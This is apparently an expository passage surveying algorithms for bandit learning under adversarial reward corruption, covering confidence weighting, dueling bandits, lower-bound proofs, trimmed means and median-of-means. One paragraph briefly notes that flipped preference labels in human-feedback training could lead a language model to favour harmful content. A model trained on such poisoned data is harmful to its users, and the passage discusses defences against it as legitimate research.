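If the actions are unrelated, each has its own feature, and this formula reduces to 1/√(λ + n(a)), or about 1/√n(a). So 1/s(x)² acts as a repetition count, even for an action the learner has never played.

Suppose the learner has shown an advert with the features (1, 0) 900 times and one with (0, 1) 100 times. Ignoring λ, 1/s(x)² is 900 for the first advert and 100 for the second. For a new advert with the features (0.6, 0.6), 1/s(x)² is 250, so the learner has as much information about this advert as if it had shown the advert 250 times.

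### Giving uncertain plays less weight

He and colleagues call their algorithm CW-OFUL. It extends OFUL, a linear form of UCB, with "confidence weights". In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It fits the feature weights to all past rewards by least squares, multiplying each squared error by that reward's confidence weight w.
2. It plays the available option with the highest value of predicted reward + β × s(x).
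3. It gives the new reward the confidence weight w = min(1, α/s(x)).

Each past play now adds wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ to the sum in V, where wᵢ is the play's confidence weight. The learner chooses the threshold α. It gives full weight to rewards from familiar options and less to rewards from unfamiliar ones. The weight depends on the option's features and the earlier plays, but not on the new reward, so the learner does not try to detect tampering.

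The weights limit what the adversary gains from each unit of corruption. If it changes the reward of play i by one unit, the prediction for an option b moves by

wᵢ |bᵀV⁻¹xᵢ| ≤ s(b) × wᵢ s(xᵢ) ≤ α s(b)

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second follows from the weight formula, which keeps wᵢ s(xᵢ) at or below α when the reward arrives, and later plays can only reduce s(xᵢ). The whole budget can therefore move the prediction by at most αC s(b).

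When the noise has a spread of about 1, He and colleagues set α to roughly √d/C. The adversary can then shift a prediction by at most about √d s(b), which is of the same order as the margin the learner already needs for noise.

Without confidence weights, the learner has no such limit. If an unusual visitor arrives and no similar visitor follows, s(xᵢ) stays large for that play, and a corrupted reward from it keeps its influence. To be safe, the learner must add a term of order C to β, which would widen the margin for every option in every round.

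### Weights for unrelated actions

With unrelated actions, an action's confidence weight depends only on how many times that action has been played. If all earlier plays counted in full, the weight of the next one would be about α√n(a), and it would reach 1 after 1/α² = C²/d plays. Because the earlier plays also have reduced weights, it takes about twice as many. The number of plays grows with the square of the budget C, as does the number needed for corruption to become smaller than noise in a simple average.

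With four unrelated adverts (d = 4), an adversary's budget of 50 and λ = 1, α is 0.04, and so is the weight of the first reward from each advert. The last two columns of the table show the largest possible shift divided by the uncertainty, assuming the adversary spends its whole budget on the most influential reward.

| Plays of the advert | Weight of the next reward | Uncertainty, equal weights | Uncertainty, CW-OFUL | Shift ÷ uncertainty, equal weights | Shift ÷ uncertainty, CW-OFUL |
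|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

After 50 plays, the adversary can still ruin the estimate under either method. With equal weights, the possible shift is seven times the learner's uncertainty, so the learner is far too confident. With CW-OFUL, the shift is never more than αC = 2 times the uncertainty, because the learner counts the 50 plays as only three.

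For unrelated adverts, this is no better than adding C/n to each confidence radius, and after 1,200 plays the adversary can shift the weighted estimate further. It helps when options share features and no single n applies, because the learner can then use one multiplier β for every option, however unevenly its past plays cover the features.

### The regret bound

With high probability, the regret in any round is at most 2β s(x), where x is the option played. To bound the total regret, He and colleagues use the fact that the sum of w s(x)² over all rounds is at most of order d log T, whatever options arrive.

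- In rounds with full weight, w = 1, so the uncertainties sum to at most order √(dT log T).
- In rounds with reduced weight, s(x) equals w s(x)²/α, so the uncertainties sum to at most order (d log T)/α, which is √d C log T.

Multiplying both by β, which is of order √d, gives a regret of order

d√T + dC

up to logarithmic factors. Both terms match the unavoidable loss. If every worse option trails the best one by at least Δ, the bound becomes d²/Δ + dC.

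He and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm from *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021), whose corruption term is dC√T. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with five features, 10,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 50, the newer bound is 750 and the older one is 25,500. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner cannot lose more than 20,000, so the older bound gives no useful guarantee in this example.

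In simulations, a version of the older method that was not given the corruption budget still had much lower regret than the unprotected algorithms once the budget reached 180, though it did worse than OFUL when there was no corruption.

A learner that does not know C can run CW-OFUL with a guess. The regret bound holds with the guess in place of C, provided the guess is at least C. He and colleagues give no guarantee for lower guesses. Guessing √T leaves the order of the corruption-free regret unchanged and covers any C up to √T, or 100 units in 10,000 rounds. He and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with corruption-free regret of order d√T can guarantee sublinear regret when C is much larger than √T.

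### Heavy-tailed rewards

He and colleagues assume that extreme noise is rare. Some rewards, such as the amount a customer spends, have *heavy-tailed* noise, where a few very large values can dominate an average even without an adversary. In 2025, Yu and colleagues published an algorithm that handles both corruption and heavy tails, provided the noise has a finite variance. It solves an optimisation problem over all past data in every round, so it slows down as data accumulate.

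*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* removes both limitations. The noise may have infinite variance, as long as the average of |noise|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. The learner updates its estimate from the latest reward alone, using the *Huber loss*, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. This limits how much any extreme reward can change the estimate. To guard against corruption, the learner also divides each error by a scale that grows with the option's uncertainty, which has the same effect as the confidence weights in CW-OFUL.

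For noise of constant size, the regret is at most of order

d T^(1/(1+ε)) + dC T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε)))

up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 1, this is the same as the bound for CW-OFUL. With ε = 0.5, five features and 10,000 rounds, the first term rises from 500 to about 2,300, and the cost of each unit of corruption rises from 5 to about 23. Heavy tails therefore make corruption more expensive in this bound, because the learner finds it harder to tell from ordinary noise.

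### Comparisons with flipped labels

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give either a score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. An annotator who deliberately picks the worse answer corrupts the comparison data.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, warn that such labels could lead a language model to favour harmful content as if people preferred it. They study the problem as a *dueling bandit*, in which the learner chooses two options per round and sees only which one wins. The probability that a beats b is

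σ(reward of a − reward of b)

where σ is an increasing function, usually the S-shaped logistic curve. The adversary sees the pair and the true label and then decides whether to flip it. C is the number of flipped labels, and regret counts the shortfall of both options.

Their algorithm, RCDB, again gives less weight to uncertain observations, which here are comparisons between options whose difference the learner knows little about. Its regret is at most of order

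(d√T + dC)/κ

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. If two answers differ greatly in quality, nearly everyone prefers the better one, and the labels say little about how much better it is. For the logistic curve, 1/κ is about 9.5 if rewards can differ by at most 2, and about 405 if they can differ by 6. A second version of the algorithm removes 1/κ from the √T term but not from the corruption term, so the bound still allows each flipped label to cost a lot.

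In experiments by Di and colleagues, RCDB did better than other dueling bandit algorithms against several kinds of adversarial feedback. RCDB's guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in features the learner knows in advance. Someone would first have to find such features for a language model's answers, so the guarantee does not directly apply to training a real model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies label flips in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

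### When varied options replace deliberate repetition

A learner may not need a special algorithm if the options vary enough on their own. Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy learner, which always plays the option with the highest predicted reward and never explores on purpose. An adversary can choose each option's typical features, but random variation then changes them slightly.

The result depends on a diversity constant λ₀. Among the options the greedy learner picks, this is the smallest average value of (vᵀx)² over all directions v of length 1. A positive λ₀ means that even the least-covered direction keeps receiving data. After t rounds, the learner has at least about λ₀t plays' worth of data in every direction, so the adversary can move a prediction by at most about C/(λ₀t). This is the familiar C/n with n = λ₀t. Adding it up over all rounds gives C log T/λ₀, and the full regret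 bound is of order

(√(dT log(dT)) + C log T)/λ₀

The greedy learner works without being given C. But if each option's feature vector has length at most 1, λ₀ cannot exceed 1/d. The corruption term is therefore at least of order dC log T, and it can be much larger if the options are similar.

In simulations with 25 options and 5,000 rounds, under an attack that reversed the sign of the rewards, regret was still growing steadily at the end when the options had no added random variation, but had nearly stopped growing when they had enough.

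Bogunovic and colleagues also ran a test with film ratings from MovieLens. Each of ten trials used one randomly chosen user, whose tastes determined the rewards. In every round, the learner chose among 30 films drawn at random from 1,682. After 20,000 rounds with a corruption budget of 150, the greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling had all recovered from every attack. The films apparently varied enough for the learners to recover without added randomness.

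Variety was probably easier to get in the test than it would be in practice, because a real recommendation system shortlists films a user is likely to enjoy, and these tend to be similar. Bogunovic and colleagues also note that a stronger attack might still make regret grow linearly.

### When rare draws have a large effect

Repetition also loses its value if the actions stay the same but their rewards change. In an *adversarial linear bandit*, an adversary chooses new feature weights in every round. The learner therefore tries to estimate how much each action would have earned in total, and regret is the difference between the best single action's total and the learner's.

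A common method is to divide each observed reward by the probability of drawing that action. If the learner shows an advert with a probability of 1%, it counts each click as 100 clicks and records zero in rounds when it shows something else, so the total is correct on average.

Di and Gu describe how a strong adversary can exploit this. If it erases a click when the learner draws the rare advert, the estimated total falls by 100. Against a weak adversary, the 1% chance of drawing that advert cancels the factor of 100 on average.

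Because of the factor 1/p, rarely played actions are again more vulnerable to corruption. Over N rounds, the learner plays the advert about n = pN times. A corruption budget of C can shift the advert's estimated total by C/p, which is C/(pN) = C/n per round.

Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, gives each action i a radius rᵢ that never decreases. They design the estimates so that a unit of corruption shifts the estimated total of action i by at most 3rᵢ, whichever action the learner drew. The learner adds a bonus of at least 3C·rᵢ to this total. The bonus is at least as large as any reduction the adversary could have caused, so the adversary cannot make the learner abandon a good action by suppressing its rewards.

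For unrelated actions, rᵢ must be at least 1/p, so an erased click can still lower a rare action's total by 100 when p is 1%. The radii nevertheless remove the factor 1/p from the regret. Suppose the probability of showing an advert falls from 2% to 1% and its radius rises from 50 to 100. The bonus rises by 50 times the multiplier, but the learner plays this advert only 1% of the time, so the increase adds only half the multiplier to the regret bound. Each further halving of p adds the same amount. The algorithm keeps p at or above 1/(4KT), so there can be at most about log₂(4KT) halvings.

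For actions with shared features, Di and Gu prove that the total cost of corruption is of order dC log(dT). For K actions, the regret is at most of order

√(dT log K) + dC

up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches the unavoidable loss against a strong adversary. For a continuous range of actions, the bound becomes d√T + dC. Liu and colleagues had reached √(d³T) + dC and left open whether the first term could be smaller.

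The constants are too large for the bound to be useful over short horizons. With five features and 10,000 rounds, the theorem multiplies the corruption budget C by more than 420. If C is 50, the bound exceeds 20,000, which is already the most the learner could lose. Di and Gu also report that two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy and carried out the detailed derivations. Di and Gu say they audited the proofs.

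The algorithm is impractical for continuous actions because the learner has to replace the continuous range with a fine grid, which in this example could need about 3 × 10²¹ actions. No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same regret. Even with a short list, the learner must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round, and Di and Gu do not know of an efficient method with a guarantee. CRW-FTRL also requires a known budget and a fixed list of actions, so it does not yet cover contextual bandits.

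## What does extra repetition cost the learner?

The repetition that protects the learner also makes it play worse actions for longer. The resulting loss of reward is easiest to calculate for an *explore-then-commit* learner, which does all its repetition at the start. It plays each of two actions n times, compares their average rewards, and then plays the action with the higher average until the horizon.

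If the worse action has a gap of Δ, playing it n times adds nΔ to the learner's regret. Without noise, the two actions' averages also differ by Δ. To reverse their order, the adversary has to shift one average by slightly more than Δ, or split that shift between them. Either way, its changes must total just over nΔ, which is about the same as the regret the learner incurs by exploring.

For n = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, exploration adds 100 units of regret and protects the learner against up to 100 units of corruption. Regret grows in proportion to protection, so protecting against 1,000 units takes 10,000 plays of each action and adds 1,000 units of regret. Too little exploration can lead to far more regret. With n = 1,000 and a horizon of a million rounds, an adversary who uses just over 100 units of corruption makes the learner play the worse action in the remaining 998,000 rounds, which adds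 another 99,800 units of regret.

A learner that knew both C and Δ could set n just above C/Δ, and exploration would add just over C to its regret. Usually it does not know the gap. Suppose it wants protection against 100 units of corruption for any gap down to 0.1, so it sets n = 1,000. If the gap turns out to be 0.5, exploration adds 500 to its regret, although just over 200 plays of each action would have been enough and would have added about 100. Elimination with the enlarged radius avoids most of this excess, since its protection adds regret of order C whatever the gap.

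### A limit for every algorithm

Algorithms more sophisticated than explore-then-commit face the same trade-off. Let R be the regret that an algorithm guarantees over a horizon of T rounds when nobody attacks. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if R is at most T/16, a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can make the regret grow in proportion to T.

Their proof compares two noiseless problems. In both, action A always gives a reward of 0.25. Action B gives 0.125 in the honest problem, where nobody interferes, and 0.375 in the attacked problem, where an adversary does.

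1. In the honest problem, each play of B loses 0.125. A learner whose regret is at most R therefore plays B at most 8R times.
2. In the attacked problem, B is the better action. Whenever the learner plays it, the adversary lowers the reward from 0.375 to 0.125, at a cost of 0.25.
3. The learner now sees exactly the rewards of the honest problem, so it behaves in the same way and plays B at most 8R times. The adversary spends at most 8R × 0.25 = 2R.
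4. Since R is at most T/16, these plays fill at most half the horizon. In all other rounds the learner plays A and loses 0.125, for a total of at least T/16.

The learner cannot detect the attack, because a good action under attack produces the same data as a bad action. It could tell the two apart only by playing B until the adversary's budget ran out, which would take more than 8R plays. If there were no attack and B were actually bad, that many plays would break the learner's guarantee.

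For a horizon of a million rounds, the proof gives these figures:

| Corruption-free regret R | Most plays of B | Budget the adversary needs | Least regret in the attacked problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 124,000 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 115,000 |

If a learner accepts ten times as much regret when there is no corruption, an adversary needs up to ten times as much corruption to attack it successfully. A successful attack still does about the same damage.

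The budget of 2R does not depend on the gap, which is 0.125 in the proof. If the gap is Δ in each problem, the learner plays B at most R/Δ times and the adversary lowers the reward by 2Δ each time, for a total of at most 2R. This is twice the rate in the explore-then-commit example because the adversary has to reproduce the honest problem exactly, whereas to fool a learner that only compares two averages, it only has to reverse their order.

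Many standard algorithms have regret that grows only with the logarithm of T when there is no corruption, so by the theorem, a corruption budget of the same order is enough to make them fail. Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee regret logarithmic in T plus a fixed power of C if the adversary is strong and the learner does not know C.

*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* contains a similar result for actions on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, where neighbouring actions have similar rewards. In the problem without an attack, the mean reward peaks at 0.25 in the lower half of the scale and is zero in the upper half. In the problem with an attack, the mean reward in the upper half rises steadily to 0.5, but the adversary sets the reward to zero whenever the learner plays there.

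A learner with expected regret R plays the upper half of the honest problem at most 4R times on average, so with probability at least one half it does so at most 8R times. The adversary needs at most 0.5 units of corruption for each such play, so 4R units are enough. With R = 1,000 and a million rounds, the adversary needs at most 4,000 units, and the learner loses at least 248,000 with probability at least one half. Smooth rewards don't protect the learner here, because the lower half looks the same in both problems.

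### What the learner gains by knowing the budget

A learner that knows C can repeat each action just often enough. For K unrelated actions, Wang and colleagues show that elimination with the enlarged radius then has regret of order

√(KT log T) + KC

if it stops eliminating once the remaining actions are too close to matter. For a fixed number of actions, the budget adds a term of order C, and the regret grows more slowly than T as long as C does.

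A learner that knows the adversary's budget must still risk extra regret to protect itself. The theorem about R also applies to a learner that has set its thresholds for a particular C. If its regret in the honest problem were at most C/2, an adversary with budget C could ruin it in the attacked problem. To be safe against 2,000 units of corruption, the learner must therefore risk losing more than 1,000 when the adversary never acts.

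On a continuous scale, the learner can lose much more than C in reward even when it knows the adversary's budget. The Lipschitz paper proves this with a small peak that could be almost anywhere. Suppose the scale is divided into 100 intervals, each 0.01 wide. The mean reward is zero except in one interval, where it rises to 0.005 in the middle, as high as the smoothness condition allows. An adversary with a budget of 100 can hide this peak for at least 20,000 plays of that interval.

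In a million rounds, the learner can play at most 50 intervals that often. If the peak is in one of the others, the learner loses 0.005 in each of at least 980,000 rounds, for a total of 4,900, which is 49 times the corruption budget. In general, this argument shows that a loss of order √(CT) is unavoidable for actions on a line. Noise alone can cause a loss of about T^(2/3) in such problems, or 10,000 over a million rounds, so corruption causes the larger loss only when C is above roughly 100.

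### Where the C² term comes from

Suppose a learner does not know the adversary's budget C but must keep its corruption-free regret R to about √T, which is close to the best possible guarantee when the gaps can be arbitrarily small. If R = √T, a strong adversary with a budget of C = 2√T can cause a loss of at least T/16, which equals C²/64. A regret bound of the form √T plus a power of C must therefore have a power of at least 2.

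Wang and colleagues reach this power with an algorithm called PE-WR (phase elimination with wide confidence radius). Like Robust Phased Elimination for an unknown budget, it uses phases that double in length and replaces C with a shrinking guess. Its guess starts at √T/K and later halves with each phase.

With two actions and a million rounds, the guess is 500 for the first ten phases and then falls to 256, 128 and so on. The next table shows what an adversary with 100 units can do in the later phases. Its last column gives the largest gap at which the adversary could make the learner drop the better action.

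| Plays of each action | Guess | Corruption term in the threshold | Largest gap at which the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.50 | none |
| 2,048 | 128 | 0.125 | none |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 16 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

As long as the guess is above 100, the learner keeps the better action with high probability. Once the guess falls to 64, the adversary can get that action removed, but only if the other action is at most 0.018 worse. By then the learner has played both actions too many times for 100 units of corruption to hide a larger difference. About 984,000 rounds remain, so the learner loses at most about 17,300 in reward from the mistake.

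In general, the guess first drops below C in a phase of order T/C rounds. With C units of corruption, the adversary can then hide a gap of at most order C²/T, which adds about C² regret over the whole horizon.

The upper limit on the guess restricts how much extra repetition can add to the regret bound. With K actions, the guess adds a term of order K × guess in each phase, so a limit of √T/K keeps that term to at most order √T per phase. The complete bound is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors.

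### A fixed guess can do better

The theorem forces a loss of order C² only when C is close to √T. Bogunovic and colleagues found no difference between known and unknown C up to about T^(1/4), or 32 units in a million rounds, because C² is then smaller than √T. They left open how much of the C² term can be avoided when C is between T^(1/4) and √T.

When there are few actions, the learner can protect against a corruption budget of up to √T/K without changing the order of its corruption-free regret, where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of actions. It can do this by running the known-budget algorithm with √T/K as a fixed guess. The regret bound of Wang and colleagues for that algorithm holds for any true budget up to the guess, and the corruption term is then K × √T/K = √T. He and colleagues use a fixed guess to the same effect for contextual bandits.

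In the example with two actions and a million rounds, the fixed guess is 500. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it adds 1,000 to the regret bound for any budget C up to 500. The shrinking guess has a corruption term of KC², which is 20,000 when C is 100 and 500,000 when C is 500. So the C² term describes how the guarantee breaks down as C approaches √T, and a learner doesn't have to lose C² at every smaller budget.

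A shrinking guess lets the learner separate close actions earlier if nobody attacks, because the threshold falls sooner. After 16,384 plays, the corruption term is 0.002, compared with 0.061 for a fixed guess of 500.

### Buying more protection in advance

A learner that worries about budgets above √T can accept more corruption-free regret. Wang and colleagues express the trade-off in exponents. If an algorithm that does not know C has regret of order

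T^α + C^β

for some α from ½ up to, but not including, 1, then β must be at least 1/α. To see why, consider a budget of order T^α. It is enough to force regret proportional to T, so the bound must be at least that large at this budget. But the bound is then T^α + T^(αβ), and this grows as fast as T only if αβ is at least 1.

Raising α from ½ to ⅔ lowers the smallest possible β from 2 to 1.5. Over a million rounds, it also raises the corruption-free regret from about 1,000 to about 10,000. With the lower β, a corruption budget of 500 adds about 11,000 to the best possible bound of this form instead of 250,000, and the adversary needs about ten times the budget to make the guarantee useless.

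Suppose the number of actions is fixed and the learner guesses that the total corruption C will be at most T^α, where T is the number of rounds. If the guess is correct, the regret is of order T^α. If C is larger, the C^(1/α) term in the regret bound exceeds T, and the bound no longer gives a useful guarantee. The learner has to choose α before it knows whether anyone will attack.

Wang and colleagues also tried to let the learner find the right setting as it goes along. They run about log₂ T copies of elimination, set to budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a master algorithm learns which copy earns the most. One version has expected regret of order

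√(KC) × T^(2/3)

With two actions, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, this bound is about 447,000, which is still informative. KC² would be two million, more than the learner could lose. But guessing a fixed budget of 5,000 gives a bound of only about 11,000, again without constants and logarithms. So far, these bounds are worse for a learner that adapts to the budget than for one that prepares for a large budget.

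### Why a weak adversary has to spend more

The proof with the honest and attacked problems works because corruption counts against the adversary only when the learner plays B. But a weak adversary must commit before the learner's choice is drawn. If the learner chooses at random and gives B a small probability in every round, the adversary must prepare a reduction of 0.25 in every round to keep the learner from telling the two problems apart. Over a million rounds, that takes 250,000 units of corruption, whereas a strong adversary needs only 2,000 against a learner with R = 1,000.

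Not knowing the budget therefore adds little to a randomising learner's regret. An unknown budget adds only a term of order KC to the bound for BARBAR and of order C to the bound for BARBAT, on top of corruption-free regret that grows like a power of log T.

For continuous actions, the benefit is less certain. The Lipschitz paper adapts the layers of Lykouris and colleagues to a weak adversary with an unknown budget. For actions on a line, the bound without corruption is of order T^(2/3), which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. A corruption budget of C multiplies this bound by about C^(1/3), so a budget of 1,000 units makes it about ten times larger. Researchers have proved only that a weak adversary's effect is at least of order C, so they do not yet know how much of this increase is necessary.

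### The bill when nobody attacks

Most learners will face less corruption than they prepare for, and many will face none. In the earlier elimination example with a gap of 0.4 and a budget of 500, protection raised the regret from about 160 to 1,480 when the adversary did nothing. By the argument above, any learner that is safe against 500 units must risk losing at least 250, so elimination's regret is roughly six times the proven minimum.

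The Lipschitz paper notes the same weakness in its own known-budget algorithm, whose regret bound stays the same even if there is no corruption. One small remedy is to cap the corruption term C/n at 1 in the confidence radius. The cap does not affect the proof, and it keeps a large budget from inflating the radius without limit when an action has been played only a few times.

Bogunovic and colleagues note that the forced repeats in RGP-PE increase regret even if the learner knows that C is zero, but they do not measure the increase. By their formulas, the minimum number of plays per action can lengthen an epoch from a base of m plays to as many as 2m, and all the extra plays go to actions that the original plan would have played less.

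## When does averaging repeated plays fail?

The C/n bound guarantees that repeating an action makes its average reward more accurate, provided the adversary's total budget C stays fixed and every play measures the same true mean. If either assumption fails, the learner's estimate can still be wrong after a million plays.

### When the adversary can alter a fixed share of plays

Suppose a faulty tracking system picks 5% of page views at random and records them as "no click". An advert with a true click rate of 60% then shows an average of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 after both 1,000 and 100,000 plays, because the total corruption grows in proportion to the number of plays.

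More plays make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate. After 1,000 plays, the 95% margin for noise is 0.043, so the learner's confidence interval still includes the true rate of 60%. After 100,000 plays, the margin is 0.004, and the interval no longer includes the true rate.

Errors of this kind are common when people supply the rewards, and surveying more people also brings in more who answer carelessly. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) cites research in which 2% to 30% of participants on Amazon's crowdwork platform gave low-quality answers.

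In one model, an adversary sees everything and may alter up to a share ε of each action's rewards. With ε = 5%, it can lower an advert's observed click rate from 60% to 55% by erasing genuine clicks. If it also adds false clicks to an advert with a true rate of 50%, both adverts show 55%. The learner can only guess between them and loses an average of 0.05 clicks per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the horizon T.

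In one way, this adversary is weaker than an adversary with a fixed budget. The 5% limit applies to each action separately and at every moment, so the adversary cannot alter any of an action's first 19 plays. This rules out attacks that need only a few corrupted plays because the action has rarely been tried.

### What medians and trimmed means can do

When rewards are continuous, a few extreme values can pull an average far from the true mean. The median is much harder to move. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) gives the example of a salary survey. If salaries can range from zero to a million dollars, false answers from 10% of respondents can move the average by about $100,000.

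If 100 of 1,000 answers are false and absurdly high, they all lie above the median, which is roughly the 500th answer in order of size. The median is therefore also the 500th of the 900 genuine answers, at about their 56th percentile. If genuine salaries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, the median moves by only about 2,800 dollars. An adversary who can choose which answers to replace would replace low ones, pushing the median to the 60th percentile, a shift of about 5,100 dollars.

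A *trimmed mean* also limits the effect of extreme values. The learner sorts the rewards, drops a share α from each end and averages the rest. Niss and Tewari prove that if α is at least ε, the error after n plays is at most

σ/(1 − 2α) × [ √(4 log t / n) + 4α√(6 log t) ]

with probability at least 1 − 4/t², for any t ≥ n. Here σ measures the spread of the genuine rewards. With σ = 1, α = 5% and t = n, the first part falls from 0.18 after 1,000 plays to 0.02 after 100,000. The second part rises from 1.4 to 1.8. This overstates the likely error, because the proof allows every altered reward that survives trimming to be as extreme as the most extreme genuine one. But some bias remains under any method.

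For yes/no rewards, neither method helps much. The median is 1 for every advert with a click rate above 50%, so it cannot separate a 60% advert from a 55% one. Trimming 5% from each end of 1,000 rewards removes 50 ones and 50 zeros. For the 60% advert with the tracking fault, this leaves a mean of 520/900, or 0.578, compared with 0.611 for the genuine rewards. False zeros look exactly like genuine zeros, so the faulty data for a 60% advert are the same as accurate data for a 57% advert. A learner that knew the fault and its rate could divide by 0.95, but no calculation can recover the true rate without that knowledge.

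### Which actions can the learner still tell apart?

Altschuler and colleagues study *best-arm identification*, where the learner tries to name the best action in as few plays as possible. They define an action's *effective gap* as its gap minus the largest biases the adversary can cause in the estimates for that action and the best one. The number of plays the learner needs grows like one over the square of the effective gap.

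For bell-shaped rewards with a standard deviation of 1, an adversary who replaces a random 5% of rewards can shift each median by up to 0.066. The effective gap is therefore the true gap minus 0.132:

| True gap | Effective gap | Plays needed, compared with no contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 1.8 times |
| 0.2 | 0.068 | 8.7 times |
| 0.1 | none | impossible |

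A better estimator would not help in the last case. Two bell curves whose centres are 0.132 apart overlap by about 95%. The adversary can use its 5% to add to each curve the part found only in the other, so the two actions produce identical data.

Altschuler and colleagues show that if all effective gaps are positive, elimination works with a threshold that allows only for noise, not contamination, because the biased estimate of the best action still settles above the others. But the learner cannot tell from the data whether the gaps are large enough. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) prove in *CRIMED* that a learner cannot construct a valid confidence interval for the true mean without knowing an upper limit on ε.

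The algorithm needs ε as an input and estimates each action's reward by its median. For Gaussian rewards with known variance, it works for any ε below one half, and its regret matches the proven minimum as the horizon T grows. The regret is logarithmic in T if the gaps between the actions' mean rewards are large enough.

The median is a poor substitute for the mean when rewards are lopsided. If most customers buy nothing, the median purchase is zero for every advert. In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore look for the action with the highest mean, though contamination still limits how precisely the learner can estimate that mean.

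Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019), in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, replaced UCB's average with a median, and Niss and Tewari used trimmed means. Niss and Tewari's regret bound has the usual order of √(KT log T), but only when a small share of rewards is altered. If the smallest gap equals σ and the horizon is 1,000 rounds, the share must be below about 0.9%. For larger shares, their bound includes a term that grows in proportion to T.

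In simulations, the method did better than this condition suggests. The learner chose among five actions with ratings from 0 to 10. The best action averaged 9 and the others averaged 8. With 5% or 10% of the ratings altered at random times, regret after 1,000 rounds rose only slightly. When the adversary altered ratings at the start, which breaks the limit on each action's share, every algorithm tested did badly.

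### When one change can be enormous

Averaging can fail when an adversary can change rewards by any amount, even if it can alter only a few of them. After 1,000 plays, a single false reward of 10,000 moves the average by about 10.

If rewards lie in a known range, clipping prevents this without changing any uncorrupted reward, but many rewards have no natural limit. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) lists investment returns, the value of sales from online adverts and delays in communication networks as examples. For such rewards, the learner has to choose a limit B and clip every reward to the range from −B to B. Each altered reward can then change the sum by at most 2B, so m of them can shift the average by at most 2Bm/n, which is the C/n bound with 2Bm in place of C.

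Clipping also cuts some genuine rewards. If the average squared reward is at most v, this changes the mean by at most v/B. A high limit therefore gives the adversary more room, while a low one distorts honest data. The sum of the two errors is smallest at

B = √(vn/(2m)), where it equals 2√(2vm/n)

With v = 1 and ten altered rewards, the best limit after 1,000 plays is about 7, and the error is at most 0.28, excluding noise. After 100,000 plays, the best limit is about 71, and the error is at most 0.028. More plays reduce the error again, but in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

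With *median-of-means*, the learner doesn't need to choose a limit. It splits the plays of an action into groups, averages each group and takes the median of these averages. Suppose it splits 1,000 plays into 25 groups of 40, and the adversary alters ten rewards. At most ten groups contain an altered reward, so at least 15 are clean. Because the clean groups are a majority, the median lies between their lowest and highest averages. This is the majority vote from the yes/no game, with group averages in place of single answers. To withstand m altered rewards, the learner needs at least 2m + 1 groups.

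The average of 40 rewards is noisier than the average of 1,000, with five times the standard deviation. Taking the median of the group averages recovers much of the lost precision, but the protection depends on the number of altered rewards staying fixed. If the adversary can alter a random 5% of all rewards, only about 13% of groups of 40 will contain no altered rewards, and more plays will not raise that share.

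Researchers developed these tools mainly for heavy-tailed noise. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) credits work from 2013 with introducing truncated means, which are similar to clipping, into UCB. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* describes later linear methods that use truncation and median-of-means. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) points out that the Huber loss is easier to apply when options never repeat, because it doesn't need repeated plays of one action.

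### When the error belongs to the action

Some errors recur on every play without any adversary. If a software bug loses one click in ten on a particular advert, a true click rate of 60% will always look like 54%. The learner will still rank this advert above one with a 30% rate but below one with a 57% rate, however long it tests them.

A wrong model causes the same problem. The earlier learner assumes that click rates are proportional to advert size, so if a small advert has a 20% click rate, it predicts 40% for one twice as large. If the larger advert's true rate is 35%, showing the small advert more often only makes the learner more confident in its wrong prediction. It has to show the large advert to discover the mistake. Algorithms that repeat a few selected actions and predict the rest are therefore vulnerable to errors in the model.

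Altschuler and colleagues' elimination results cover recurring errors from any source, as long as the effective gaps are positive. But some faster elimination methods no longer work, because they allow the learner to drop the best action if a nearly equal one remains. When every estimate has its own bias, an action that looks nearly equal may be much worse, and these errors can add up each time the learner drops the best remaining action.

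### When the true rewards drift

If an advert's true click rate changes, the learner can discard old plays and average only the w most recent plays. This weakens its protection against corruption, because an adversary with budget C can shift the shorter average by C/w.

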